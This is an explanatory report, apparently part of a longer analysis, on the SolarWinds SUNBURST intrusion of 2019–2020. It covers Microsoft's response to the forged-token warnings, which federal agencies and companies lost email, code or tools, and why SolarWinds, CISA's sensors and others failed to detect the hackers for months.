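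Harris reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that decides which reported weaknesses the company should fix. By his account, the team declined to act because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server, which it considered the security boundary. Harris disagreed because Microsoft was telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data, yet for those who used AD FS, it was only as safe as a server in their own office.

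Harris also proposed that, as a stopgap, Microsoft tell customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, which let staff reach both local and cloud services after logging in once. He said a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers and that the change would disrupt federal employees, who logged in with smart cards. According to Harris, the manager also feared losing a large government cloud contract and an advantage over Okta, a rival login company. In 2018 Harris and a colleague realised that a forged token would also bypass second-factor checks, but he said the response team still would not act. He left in August 2020, four months before the intrusion became public.

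Microsoft did not dispute the details of Harris's account, but it defended its decision. A spokesperson said that its assessment of the issue "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". Smith had given senators a fuller defence in 2021. He said that the hackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service, that the token format was an industry standard many companies supported, and that the hackers forged tokens only after gaining extensive control of a victim's network. He also said that five precautions, including second-factor checks and tighter limits on users' access, would probably have prevented almost all the damage.

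When members of a House committee asked Smith about the story on the day it appeared, he said he had not read it. Tech Policy Press' *TRANSCRIPT* records him complaining that publishing it that morning was a "classic" tactic. ProPublica replied that it had sent Microsoft detailed questions nearly two weeks earlier and asked to interview Smith.

Much of the case against Microsoft does not depend on Harris, because other evidence shows that the company had at least three years' warning. The security firm CyberArk published a description of the technique in November 2017, named it "Golden SAML" after the token format, and released a working demonstration. Smith testified that Microsoft learned of the technique then, and later told Congress that its researchers had reviewed the publication and decided to focus on other priorities. In March 2019, after notifying Microsoft, researchers from the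 security firm Mandiant showed a conference audience how to carry out a similar attack.

Harris's account matters more for the claims that Microsoft knew earlier and that commercial motives influenced its decision. Three former colleagues told ProPublica that he had described the product team's refusal to them at the time, so he is unlikely to have invented the dispute afterwards, but they were repeating what he had told them. Harris also now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. Microsoft did not contest the details, which supports his account but is not an admission about motive.

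Smith and Harris also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. AD FS signed tokens with a key that cloud services trusted, as its designers intended, so Smith could say that the hackers had not exploited a fault in the product. But an attacker who stole that one key from a customer's local server could open all of the customer's cloud accounts. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, made a similar point in a report carried by NDTV, saying that the abuse of identities suggested cloud companies might be neglecting unlikely but severe failures at the root of their security.

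A warning in 2017 would probably have helped some victims. The New York Police Department turned off seamless single sign-on after Harris explained the risk to a senior IT official there, and Microsoft gave customers similar advice after the intrusion. But hackers who already controlled a network had other ways into Office 365 and used them in most of the cases Microsoft identified. The 15% may still include some of the most important victims, since ProPublica reports that the hackers used the weakness against several federal agencies, including the Treasury.

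## Which agencies were breached, and what was taken?

The hackers broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House. Most of what they are known to have taken from the government was email. Officials have often disclosed whose mailboxes the hackers could open, but seldom which messages they read or copied. There is no public evidence that the hackers reached a classified network.

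### Reconciling the counts

On 14 December 2020, SolarWinds told the SEC that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 might have had a tainted version (Krebs on Security, 2020). In May 2021 the company explained that it had based the 18,000 figure on download records, and that some journalists had mistaken it for the number of customers the hackers broke into. Some customers downloaded a tainted update but never installed it. Others installed it on a server with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not connect to the hackers' servers.

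By then, SolarWinds estimated that the hackers had broken into fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. It based this on a sample of DNS records, which suggested that very few of the servers with internet access had communicated with the hackers' command server. SolarWinds had an interest in reporting a low number, and a sample can miss victims, but the government arrived at a similar figure.

On 17 February 2021, Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser for cyber, told reporters that the hackers had compromised nine agencies and about 100 companies, and warned that investigators might find more (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021). In January, the agencies coordinating the response had said "fewer than ten" agencies were compromised, TechTarget reported. On 12 March, an official still referred to nine (White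 House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials*, 2021).

SolarWinds and the White House may have counted different sets of victims. SolarWinds counted only customers hacked through SUNBURST, but Neuberger did not say whether her total of about 109 included victims breached by other routes. If it did, and CISA's rough estimate that they made up 30% of victims applied, about 76 would have had a connection to SolarWinds, which fits the company's estimate. If it did not, her total would slightly exceed the company's estimate, but both figures are too rough for the difference to matter much.

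Some sources still give higher numbers. According to SecurityWeek, initial reports said the hackers had breached more than 250 organisations, before the government gave its lower count. NCJA's *Federal Courts Suffered Staggering Cybersecurity Breach*, a 2022 news summary, refers to a dozen federal agencies, including the courts. The White House did not name the nine agencies it counted in either briefing, so outsiders have compiled their own lists. Their totals depend on whether they include the courts, which are not part of the executive branch, and whether they count agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately from their parent departments.

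Neuberger's count also excluded state and foreign governments. Fortune (2020) cited people familiar with the investigation as saying the hackers had breached at least three US states. *U.S. Treasury, Commerce Depts. Hacked Through SolarWinds Compromise* (Krebs on Security, 2020) reported that FireEye had found victims in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East.

### Treasury

Treasury and Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials briefed congressional staff in December 2020. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, summarized the briefing in the committee's *Wyden Statement Following Treasury and IRS Briefing on SolarWinds Hack*. According to the statement, the Treasury breach began in July, and Microsoft had told the department that the hackers had compromised dozens of email accounts. They had also broken into systems in Departmental Offices, where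 Treasury's highest-ranking officials work. The department did not yet know everything they had done there, or precisely what they had stolen. The IRS said it had no evidence that the hackers had breached it or affected taxpayers' data.

Wyden added that the breach "seems to involve" hackers stealing encryption keys from government servers. He did not say which keys, though he may have meant the signing keys used to forge login tokens. He made the remark while criticising officials who wanted backdoors in encrypted products.

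### Homeland Security

The hackers got into email at the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for defending civilian agencies against hackers. Suderman (2021), in *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails*, reported for the Associated Press that they had accessed the accounts of Chad Wolf, then the acting secretary, and of cybersecurity staff whose jobs included hunting for foreign hackers. Wolf would say only that he had several email accounts as secretary. Nobody has said publicly which of those accounts the hackers opened or what they found.

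A DHS spokeswoman said the hackers had targeted "a small number of employees' accounts". Levine and Barr (2021), in *SolarWinds cyberhack gained access to then-acting DHS chief's emails*, cited three people who said the breach had reached Wolf and dozens of other officials. Both statements could be true, since dozens of people are a small number in a department that employs more than 200,000. Whose accounts were breached matters more than how many. Levine and Barr also reported that the hackers might have compromised the email of top officials at CISA, which was coordinating much of the clean-up. If so, the hackers might have been able to read CISA's plans for the response as it made them.

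Senior officials evidently took that risk seriously. According to Suderman, Wolf and others switched to newly wiped phones and the encrypted messaging app Signal in the days after the discovery. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that CISA lacked adequate backup communication systems, staff and secure space during the response.

### Justice

The Department of Justice has published the most detailed account. In a statement the following month, it said it had learned of the intrusion into its Office 365 email on 24 December 2020. JURIST's *DOJ email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack* (2021) reported that the department believed at that point that the hackers had accessed up to 3% of its mailboxes. The department employs more than 100,000 people, so 3% could mean thousands of mailboxes.

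The Department of Justice later listed 27 US attorneys' offices, which prosecute federal crimes in their districts, where the hackers had compromised at least one employee's account. The hackers got into the accounts of at least 80% of staff in the four New York offices. One of these, the Southern District of New York, covers Manhattan and handles many of the country's largest financial and national security cases. Prosecutors may discuss evidence, witnesses and unfiled charges by email.

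The Justice Department believes the hackers had access from about 7 May to 27 December 2020. The exposed material included every email and attachment sent, received or stored in the accounts during that time, so it could have included messages written long before May. However, the department said only that it was responding "as if" the hackers had access to everything in those accounts. That is a sensible assumption for a victim, but it doesn't establish how much the hackers read or copied. Neuberger made a similar assumption about the whole operation when she said that any files or emails on a compromised network had probably been exposed.

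The hackers could still reach the mailboxes two weeks after CISA ordered agencies to disconnect Orion, and apparently for three days after the Justice Department discovered the intrusion. The department has not described the access method it shut off, but the dates suggest that disconnecting Orion was not enough to block it.

### State, Commerce and other agencies

Much less is public about the other departments. Packet Storm's *SolarWinds hackers accessed DHS acting secretary's emails* cites reports from Reuters, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* that the tainted update had affected the State and Commerce departments and the National Institutes of Health. An "affected" agency could have suffered anything from a dormant backdoor to the theft of years of email.

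Reuters reported early on that hackers had taken information from Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy. ProPublica wrote in 2024 that the hackers had stolen intelligence from NIH, without saying what it was. None of these reports identifies the systems that the hackers reached at State or anything they copied there. The reports therefore don't show that the SVR got diplomats' correspondence, though a foreign intelligence service would plainly want it.

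Some agencies found it hard to say whether they were victims. The FAA, for example, told the Associated Press in mid-February 2021 that the operation had not affected it, but said a few days later that it was still investigating. A former administration official then confirmed to Suderman that the FAA was a victim and said the agency had struggled for weeks to work out how many of its servers ran SolarWinds software.

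### Energy and the nuclear weapons agency

The most alarming early reports concerned the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. On 17 December 2020, Bertrand (2020), in *Nuclear weapons agency breached amid massive cyber onslaught*, reported for Politico that the department and the NNSA had evidence of hackers in their networks. Officials told her that they had found suspicious activity at:

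- the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which holds sensitive data about the electricity grid;
- Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories, which carry out nuclear weapons research;
- the Office of Secure Transportation, which moves enriched uranium and other nuclear materials;
- the Richland Field Office, which oversees the clean-up of a former plutonium production site in Washington state.

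The officials said that the hackers had done more damage at FERC than elsewhere but did not describe the damage. They also said that the department still did not know whether the hackers had accessed anything, so the "suspicious activity" at some of these sites may have been only SUNBURST's automatic first contact. Bertrand suggested that the hackers might have attacked FERC to disrupt the grid. However, the agencies coordinating the response later described the operation as intelligence gathering, and data about the grid would be valuable to spies with no immediate plan to sabotage it.

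The Department of Energy disputed the severity of the breach but acknowledged that it had happened. In the *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), its spokeswoman, Shaylyn Hynes, said that the investigation had so far found malware on "business networks only", and that it had not affected the department's essential national security functions, including those of the NNSA. DW's *Cyberattack on US Department of Energy* (2020) presented this as a denial of Politico's report. But The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack* reported that Hynes had also confirmed that the operation had affected the NNSA's own business networks. E&E News' *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft* reported that the NNSA and both laboratories referred questions to her statement.

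The reports of affected nuclear sites and the department's statement can both be right. A weapons laboratory has ordinary office systems such as email, payroll and purchasing, and an intruder could enter those without reaching weapons designs or controls. A person familiar with the matter told Fortune that the NNSA breach had affected unclassified systems, which supports this reading.

However, Hynes's statement did not rule out that the hackers took something important. She spoke less than a week after the discovery and described only where investigators had found malware. Because the hackers often deleted their backdoors, they could have entered other systems without leaving malware there. A former senior official later told Suderman that the hackers had obtained the private schedules of Energy officials, including the secretary, Dan Brouillette. ProPublica's 2024 article listed the NNSA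 among the agencies from which the hackers stole intelligence, again without details. It is reasonable to conclude that the hackers entered unclassified networks at the NNSA and took information from the Energy Department, but no public evidence supports the claim that they took nuclear weapons secrets.

### The federal courts

On 6 January 2021 the judiciary disclosed an "apparent compromise" of the federal courts' electronic case-file system. The Federal Bar Association's *Sealed Filings in Federal Cases May Have Been Compromised* lists wiretap applications, national security matters and trade secrets among the confidential documents reportedly at risk. The courts began accepting their most sensitive filings only on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and stored them on computers separate from the main system.

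Many people understood this breach to be part of the SolarWinds operation. Krebs on Security (2021), for example, wrote that the hackers had compromised the judiciary's systems through the SolarWinds supply-chain attack. The U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021) is less definite and never says that anyone entered the filing system through Orion. It says the courts had stopped using Orion after CISA's order, then describes an audit of vulnerabilities in the filing system itself and attributes the apparent compromise to them.

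In July 2022 Jerrold Nadler, then chair of the House Judiciary Committee, said instead that "three hostile foreign actors" had attacked the filing system in a breach dating back to early 2020. NCJA's summary treats this breach as separate from SolarWinds. Russia could have been one of the three, but Nadler did not name them. It is therefore doubtful whether the SVR stole data from the filing system through Orion, although the courts did use the product.

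In a letter to the chief justice, Wyden (2025) complained that the judiciary had still not explained the 2020 breach or notified the people whose information was stolen. He added that foreign hackers had broken into the same system again in 2025, reportedly through security holes discovered five years earlier.

### What technology companies lost

Neuberger said that many of the companies the hackers broke into were technology firms, some of whose products could give the hackers a way into other organisations. The thefts from these firms most closely match what an intruder might want from an AI lab, because the hackers sought source code and specialised tools as well as correspondence.

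The hackers stole FireEye's "red team" tools, which its staff used to imitate real attackers when testing customers' defences. FireEye disclosed the theft on 8 December 2020, before it had traced the intrusion to Orion. According to DW, the hackers had mainly looked for information about FireEye's government customers, and the company had so far seen no sign that they had taken customer data. The tools may therefore have been a secondary target.

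FireEye quickly released more than 300 countermeasures for its customers and the public to make the stolen tools less useful, SiliconANGLE (2020) reported. Neither FireEye nor CISA had evidence at the time that anyone had used the tools in an attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *FireEye cybersecurity firm’s ‘Red Team’ tools hacked in ‘state-sponsored attack’*.

The tools stolen from FireEye were probably less dangerous than those stolen earlier from the NSA, which North Korea and Russia used in attacks that cost more than $10 billion, according to a comparison in *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020). The NSA builds its own weapons, while FireEye based its tools largely on malware it had already seen others use, so the SVR would have learned relatively little that was new from them. Using another firm's tools can still help a hacker avoid identification.

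At Microsoft, the hackers sought source code. The company announced on 31 December 2020 that they had used an internal account to view code in several repositories, and it published its final findings in February 2021. According to Microsoft (2021), the hackers first viewed a file in late November and lost access after the company noticed unusual activity in December and secured the affected accounts. They kept trying to get back in until early January, weeks after the operation had become public.

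In nearly all the repositories they reached, the hackers searched for something and opened only a few of the files that came up. From a small number they downloaded code for parts of three products:

- Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, including some of its security and identity code;
- Intune, which organisations use to manage employees' computers and phones;
- Exchange, its email server.

The intruders did not access all the code for any single product. Microsoft said the intruders' search terms suggested they were looking for secrets such as passwords and keys, which programmers sometimes leave in code by mistake. Microsoft forbids this and uses automated tools to enforce the rule. When it checked the repositories again, including old versions of the code, it found no credentials that would have worked on its live systems.

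Microsoft found no evidence that the hackers had reached customer data or the systems that run its services, or had used its systems to attack anyone else. It was investigating itself, and its conclusions depend on how complete its records were. But it volunteered the embarrassing fact that hackers had downloaded its identity code, and no other source has contradicted its account. The loss could still matter in the long run, because Microsoft could not take back the copies and anyone who has them can keep searching the source code for flaws.

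The hackers also stole from SolarWinds. The company believes that they gathered source code for Orion and some of its other products, and moved files to a server from which they could send them out of the network. They also moved a file that may have come from its customer portal. The portal's databases held customers' names and email addresses, encrypted login credentials, the internet addresses from which customers had downloaded software, and identifiers for registered Orion servers. If the file contained this data, it could have helped the hackers work out which organisations ran Orion and which were worth pursuing.

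### Did the hackers reach a classified network?

No official has publicly said that the hackers reached classified systems. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told CNBC that his department had not yet found evidence of a breach of its classified systems, according to Vumetric's *SolarWinds hackers breached US Treasury officials’ email accounts* (2020). The Energy Department's statement and Fortune's source also point to unclassified networks.

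The US government keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet. Even if an agency had installed a tainted update on one, SUNBURST should have stayed idle there because it couldn't receive commands.

The evidence is still far from conclusive. Mnuchin spoke about one department early in the investigation, and a government that found the SVR in a classified network might well keep that secret. CISA's order did not cover military, intelligence or other national security systems, so the public record of the clean-up contains little about them.

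Unclassified email can also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can show who is working on a subject, whom they meet and what they are worried about. When Neuberger was asked in February 2021 what kinds of communications the breach had affected, she said the answer varied by agency but that there was "a national security impact".

### Why there is no full public account

Neuberger said the White House had sent the agencies a common set of questions about what the hackers had obtained, but she did not give their answers. The White House also had the nine agencies arrange independent reviews of their clean-up work to confirm that the hackers were gone. Most of these reviews were complete by mid-March 2021. Working out what the hackers had taken is harder, partly because some agencies had not kept the necessary logs.

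In May 2021 President Biden established the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled loosely on the agency that investigates plane crashes, and ordered it to begin with a public investigation of SolarWinds. The board never investigated SolarWinds. By the time it started work in early 2022, the leaders of Homeland Security and CISA had assigned it a different subject, a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, open-source software that runs on millions of computers.

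Rob Silvers, the Homeland Security official who chaired the board, told ProPublica that government and industry had already "closely studied" SolarWinds, and that the board should work on cases with more left to learn. Wyden feared that the board had avoided the case because it would have had to document serious negligence by the government, whose officials held eight of the board's fifteen seats. ProPublica, which had recently published Andrew Harris's account of his warnings about forged tokens, argued that the board had also missed the chance to examine Microsoft's part in the intrusion.

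In a draft report, GAO agreed with the critics that the board had not carried out the president's order, and it recommended that the board review SolarWinds. Homeland Security objected that another review would duplicate earlier work and waste resources, and that the order's 90-day deadline had been unachievable. GAO then changed its finding to "fully implemented". It accepted two documents as substitutes: the board's Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, and a secret 2021 review by the National Security Council. GAO had not read the secret review and relied on interviews with people who had contributed to it.

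Security firms had studied the malware thoroughly, as Silvers said, but neither they nor GAO had published a full account of what each agency lost. GAO's 2022 study focused on the effect on the government, and GAO told ProPublica that it had not approached Microsoft for the study. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, pointed out that a secret report could not give other defenders the detailed public account they needed.

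The board later showed what such a review could achieve. After Chinese hackers broke into senior US officials' email through Microsoft in 2023, the board's report blamed a "cascade of security failures" at the company, and Microsoft promised to carry out all the report's recommendations. Homeland Security doubted that a SolarWinds review would have uncovered those failings in time to prevent the Chinese intrusion. The board is unlikely to return to the question soon. According to Wyden's letter, President Trump dismissed all its members on the second day of his new term in January 2025 and had not replaced any of them by late August.

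## Why did nobody notice for so long?

Between June and October 2020, the Justice Department and two security firms, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks, each noticed suspicious activity involving a server that ran Orion. None of them worked out that SolarWinds itself had shipped the malware, and the hackers carried on until FireEye discovered this in December.

### How long the hackers went undetected

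The length of the delay depends on when we start counting. We measure all the times below up to 12 December 2020, when FireEye warned SolarWinds' chief executive.

| Counting from | Date | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known entry into SolarWinds | January 2019 | about 23 months |
| First Orion release with the harmless test code | October 2019 | about 14 months |
| First Orion release with SUNBURST | March 2020 | about 9 months |
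| Earliest dated access to a customer's email, at the Justice Department | about 7 May 2020 | about 7 months |

SolarWinds failed to find an intruder in its own network for 23 months. Its customers had at most nine months to notice SUNBURST, which did nothing visible for the first two weeks after they installed it.

The May date is less certain because the hackers may have reached the Justice Department's email without using Orion. The earliest precisely dated step that certainly involved SUNBURST came on 30 June 2020, when the hackers replied to a backdoor at a US think tank and directed the backdoor to a second server. That was 165 days before the discovery.

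### Early signs at SolarWinds

Much of the public information about SolarWinds' handling of the warnings comes from the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), which is one side's case. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024) reports that a judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including the claim that the company's disclosure controls had failed. At that stage, a judge decides whether the alleged facts would break the law, not whether they are true. The complaint also quotes SolarWinds employees' emails and chat messages, which are better evidence than the SEC's interpretation of them.

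The first odd events of 2020 involved a different product, which SolarWinds sold to managed service providers, companies that run other firms' IT. In the first half of the year, hackers attacked at least nine of these providers through SolarWinds' products, each time with the right login details on the first attempt. In March, SolarWinds learned that attackers had a list of 19,000 of its customers, which helped them pick out those without two-factor authentication. The company never established where the logins or the list came from. Some of its staff, including a senior security manager, suspected a breach of SolarWinds' own systems.

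Those systems did have an intruder, but no public evidence connects the SVR to these attacks. Some involved ransomware, which would be a strange choice for spies trying to stay hidden. Still, a thorough search for whoever had stolen the logins might also have found the SVR's hackers.

### The Justice Department's trial server

In January 2021, SolarWinds disclosed two earlier customer support cases that it now thought might be related to SUNBURST (iTnews, *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*). SolarWinds said it had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies but had not found the cause. It did not name either customer. The SEC describes what are probably the same two cases, and calls the customers "Agency A" and "Cybersecurity Firm B". In testimony the SEC quotes, SolarWinds' head of security, Timothy Brown, refers to the agency as "DOJ".

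According to the SEC, the department installed Orion in May 2020 to decide whether to buy it. In June it told SolarWinds that the software was contacting websites for no known reason, and asked the company to investigate. SolarWinds traced the traffic to BusinessLayer, the part of Orion that contained SUNBURST, and found that it was trying to send out information about the department's network.

SolarWinds seems to have misinterpreted what it found. SUNBURST's messages imitated those of the Orion Improvement Program, which sent data to a server that SolarWinds ran. Brown testified that the traffic looked as though it came from extra software installed on the customer's machine and "targeting SolarWinds". In July he considered whether the attacker was already in the department's network or somebody was studying Orion for use in larger attacks. The second explanation was close to the truth,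 but he does not seem to have considered that SolarWinds had already delivered the attack in an update.

If SolarWinds had decompiled the file on the department's server, or compared it with a fresh build of the same version, it could have found code that none of its developers had written. Checking Orion's source code would not have revealed the added code, because the official copy did not contain it.

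Some employees rightly worried about an undetected exploit. On 18 June one wrote, "My biggest concern is that we have exploit somewhere", and added that other cases might be going unnoticed. But the investigation had also uncovered many ordinary flaws in Orion, and the company had too few engineers to fix them. In September an engineering manager asked Brown and others to formally accept the risk from Orion's older flaws, because the engineers could not keep up with that month's new security issues.

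SolarWinds scored incidents from 0 (minimal) to 3 (high), and it gave the Justice Department's case a 0. A compromise that other customers were also susceptible to should have scored at least 2, which would have required staff to tell the chief executive.

The Justice Department believes the hackers had access to its email from about 7 May. SUNBURST waited at least 12 days before activating, so a copy of Orion installed in May could not have activated it before about the 13th. The hackers therefore probably got in another way, possibly through a different Orion server elsewhere in the department. They could apparently read the department's email while it was asking SolarWinds about the trial server.

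### What Volexity saw at a think tank

Volexity encountered the same hackers three times at an unnamed US think tank. When it first found them, they had been there undetected for several years, according to its report *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020). After Volexity removed them, they returned through a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, the think tank's email server. Towards the end of that second intrusion, they used the forged Duo cookie to get past the second-factor check.

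The third time, in July 2020, the hackers came in through Orion. Volexity spotted suspicious administrator commands on the email server and oddities in how mobile devices were synchronising with it. The hackers had exported selected people's mail received since 1 March. They packed it into password-protected archives, gave at least one the name of an image file, and left the archives on the webmail server, where they could be downloaded like any other web page. They then deleted the records of the export requests.

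Volexity concluded that the intrusion had probably started on the Orion server, but it did not know how the hackers had gotten in. They might have exploited an unknown flaw in Orion or reached the server some other way. Somebody had restarted the affected machines several times before Volexity arrived, which erased much of the evidence in their memory. Volexity therefore felt it was "not in a position" to report the matter to SolarWinds.

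That is understandable, because a vendor can do little with a report that its product might be involved. But SolarWinds had received the Justice Department's report only a few weeks before. A second report in July, even a vague one, would have made it harder to treat the first as an isolated incident.

That month Volexity also found a way to identify the hackers' control servers. The hackers had accidentally configured them to answer requests from anyone on the internet, and the servers' replies listed certain technical details in an unusual order. Volexity searched for other servers that replied in the same way and found nine, which held certificates for nine domains. One was the domain to which the hackers had directed the think tank's backdoor. Other organisations could have searched their own records for these domains, but Volexity did not publish the list until 14 December, the day after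 FireEye's announcement. The hackers had fixed the configuration by then.

### Palo Alto Networks' blocked download

Palo Alto Networks uses the security software it sells. When one of its Orion servers tried to download Cobalt Strike, the software blocked the attempt because of how the server was behaving. The company says it isolated the server, investigated, and updated its products to recognise the traces it had found. It thought this was "an isolated incident" until 13 December. The update would have helped few other victims, because the hackers used different files and domains for each victim.

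According to the SEC, "Cybersecurity Firm B", which appears to be Palo Alto Networks, told SolarWinds in October 2020 that BusinessLayer had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. SolarWinds employees saw the resemblance to the Justice Department's case almost at once. Several pointed it out in a group chat on 5 November, but a security employee wrote that he would prefer nobody to mention it on that day's call with the customer, and a senior security manager agreed.

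During the call, Firm B asked whether SolarWinds had ever seen Orion behave this way. The employee said it had not, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds' staff suggested the cause was an older flaw that Firm B had failed to patch. Firm B replied that it seemed to be an unknown vulnerability and urged SolarWinds to treat the incident as the work of an outside attacker. SolarWinds scored this incident 0 too, on the grounds that it affected a single customer.

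Ramakrishna gave NPR a milder account of the Palo Alto case. He said the two companies had investigated together but nobody could pinpoint a supply-chain attack at that stage, so the support ticket was closed. He became chief executive of SolarWinds only in January 2021, so he had not witnessed these events. His account may be true, since neither company found the cause. But if the SEC is right about the call, SolarWinds withheld the fact most likely to help, that another customer had caught the same component doing much the same thing.

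Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, later said SolarWinds should have been more vigilant (CRN, *SolarWinds Should Have Been More ‘Vigilant’*). The criticism was fair, but his own company had also examined a compromised Orion server and missed the backdoor.

### Why government sensors missed the traffic

CISA runs sensors called EINSTEIN at the edges of civilian agencies' networks. They record which computers communicate with the outside, compare the traffic with signs of known attacks, and block some of it. Senator Wyden asked why EINSTEIN had failed to detect SUNBURST contacting the hackers' domain. CISA (2021) replied in a letter that EINSTEIN was "not designed to detect an unknown threat like the SolarWinds attack".

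While the operation was under way, nobody had given EINSTEIN any indicators of it to match. A sensor that looks for known malicious domains will miss a new one, and the hackers had chosen theirs to resemble an ordinary cloud service. CISA also said that a growing share of agencies' traffic was encrypted, which prevented part of EINSTEIN from inspecting the data it needed. This would have mattered for the backdoor's later web connections, but it explains less about the first contacts, because DNS lookups usually travel unencrypted.

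Another weakness was that the sensors were at the edge of each network, so they could miss an intruder moving between machines inside it. When hackers logged in to an agency's Office 365 accounts from elsewhere on the internet, their traffic could go straight to Microsoft without passing the agency's sensors.

CISA had a tool that used machine learning to look for suspicious traffic without relying on known signs of an attack. It ran at two internet providers, and CISA conceded that the tool had limited ability to detect malicious activity. CISA said that comparable commercial products had also missed the intrusions, and that it knew of no agency or company whose technology for spotting unusual network behaviour would have caught them.

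That defence is fair to EINSTEIN but too pessimistic about detection in general. The Justice Department, which CISA helps to protect, had noticed Orion's strange traffic a year before CISA sent the letter. Palo Alto's software had blocked a later stage of the attack by monitoring the server rather than the network's edge. By the time of the letter, CISA was also moving its own detection towards monitoring servers.

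EINSTEIN's sensors had recorded some of the evidence, but the system could not detect the intrusion until private companies supplied the hackers' domains and other traces. In Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*, the CISA official Matt Hartman said EINSTEIN then flagged suspicious traffic from a handful of agencies, whose investigations identified more victims.

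Homeland Security's inspector general later reviewed CISA's ability to detect such attacks and found, according to HSToday, that the agency had improved since 2020 but still had work to do. The inspector general recommended that CISA assess how much staff, funding and access to intelligence its detection work needed. The review also called for a long-term plan for who would own and run data analysis for the wider programme that includes EINSTEIN.

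### What missing logs concealed

After the discovery, agencies needed old logs to work out when the hackers had arrived and what they had done. Officials told GAO that some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022).

These periods were too short for this intrusion. If an agency stopped deleting its logs on 13 December 2020, a 90-day archive would have reached back to mid-September and a 180-day archive to mid-June. Neither would have covered May, when Microsoft thinks the hackers began working by hand on victims' networks. The Treasury breach began in July, so 180 days of logs could have captured the start, but 90 days would have missed roughly the first two months.

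Keeping logs for longer would have helped only if they recorded the right events. Six agencies told GAO that they could not generate and keep enough data to determine what had happened on their networks. The hackers made this worse by switching off event logging before periods of intensive activity. An official quoted by SC Media called log retention "a particular challenge" for investigators. The government has since set logging rules for agencies.

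The gaps also left doubt about whether the hackers had gone. In June 2021, six months after the discovery, CISA was still helping to finish removing the hackers from several agencies that had evidence of deeper intrusions. GAO warned in January 2022 that the hackers might still have undiscovered access to some government and company networks. An agency without good records from 2020 would have struggled to rule that out.

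### How FireEye found the intrusion

FireEye began to uncover the intrusion in November 2020, when its security team noticed that one employee had two phones registered, NPR reported. Staff had to confirm their logins with a registered device. The team asked the employee about the second phone and learned that the employee had not registered it. The hackers had stolen the employee's login details and registered their own phone so they could pass the second-factor check.

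FireEye then found intruders posing as its employees and stealing its tools, but no phishing email or malware that explained how they had got in. The earliest trace of them was on a server running Orion. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told senators that his investigators decompiled Orion only after their other leads had run out. They found SUNBURST in the decompiled code. The investigation took only a few weeks, from the discovery of the phone to when FireEye warned SolarWinds.

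Luck certainly played a part. If the hackers had found a way in that did not involve registering a device, or if the employee had forgotten about an old phone, FireEye might have taken much longer to find them. But somebody at FireEye had to see the registration and think it worth a call. The hackers had also made other mistakes, such as the exposed servers that Volexity found in July. They were working in around 100 organisations, many of them technology firms with capable security staff, and each new victim gave them another chance to make a mistake.

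Even a victim that found a clue might not trace it to the cause. Volexity had got as far as the Orion server, and SolarWinds had identified the right component. FireEye went further because it investigated break-ins for a living, employed people who could take apart another company's software, and had lost something valuable enough to justify the effort. The hackers broke into one of the organisations best able to catch them, presumably because they thought its tools and information about government customers were worth the risk.

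If FireEye hadn't found SUNBURST, somebody else might have eventually. SolarWinds had two matching reports by November, and Firm B was still pressing it for help. But the hackers had stopped adding the backdoor to new versions of Orion and were deleting their malware from victims' networks once they had other ways in. If the discovery had come a year later, investigators might have found much less evidence.

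### Were the attackers too skilled, or the defenders too careless?

Officials stressed the hackers' skill, which CISA's alert described as "sophistication and complex tradecraft", and the evidence supports this. Even FireEye, a cybersecurity company, had installed the tainted update. It would be unreasonable to expect an ordinary government IT department to have found the backdoor by examining the update in March or April 2020.

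The hackers' skill is a weaker explanation for why they went unnoticed inside SolarWinds. The SEC alleges that they copied staff emails without triggering the company's software for detecting data theft, because they had logged in from an unmanaged device and the software was not installed on such devices. If the allegation is true, they did not need exceptional skill to avoid triggering it.

FireEye said the hackers' methods of avoiding detection also gave defenders "some opportunities" to spot them. For example, the hackers used different accounts to move between machines, so a single computer might log in to many others using many different accounts. Few employees have any reason to do that, and an organisation that monitored its internal logins could have looked for the pattern.

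I think the hackers' skill explains most of the delay before June 2020, at least for customers, and the way people handled the warnings explains most of the delay after it. By that June, the Justice Department had seen the traffic and SolarWinds had traced it to BusinessLayer. Finding the backdoor then depended less on better sensors than on somebody taking the suspicious file apart and the organisations sharing what they had seen. If SolarWinds had found the backdoor that month, it could have warned its customers before the hackers entered the Treasury's email in July.

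## What would have stopped it?

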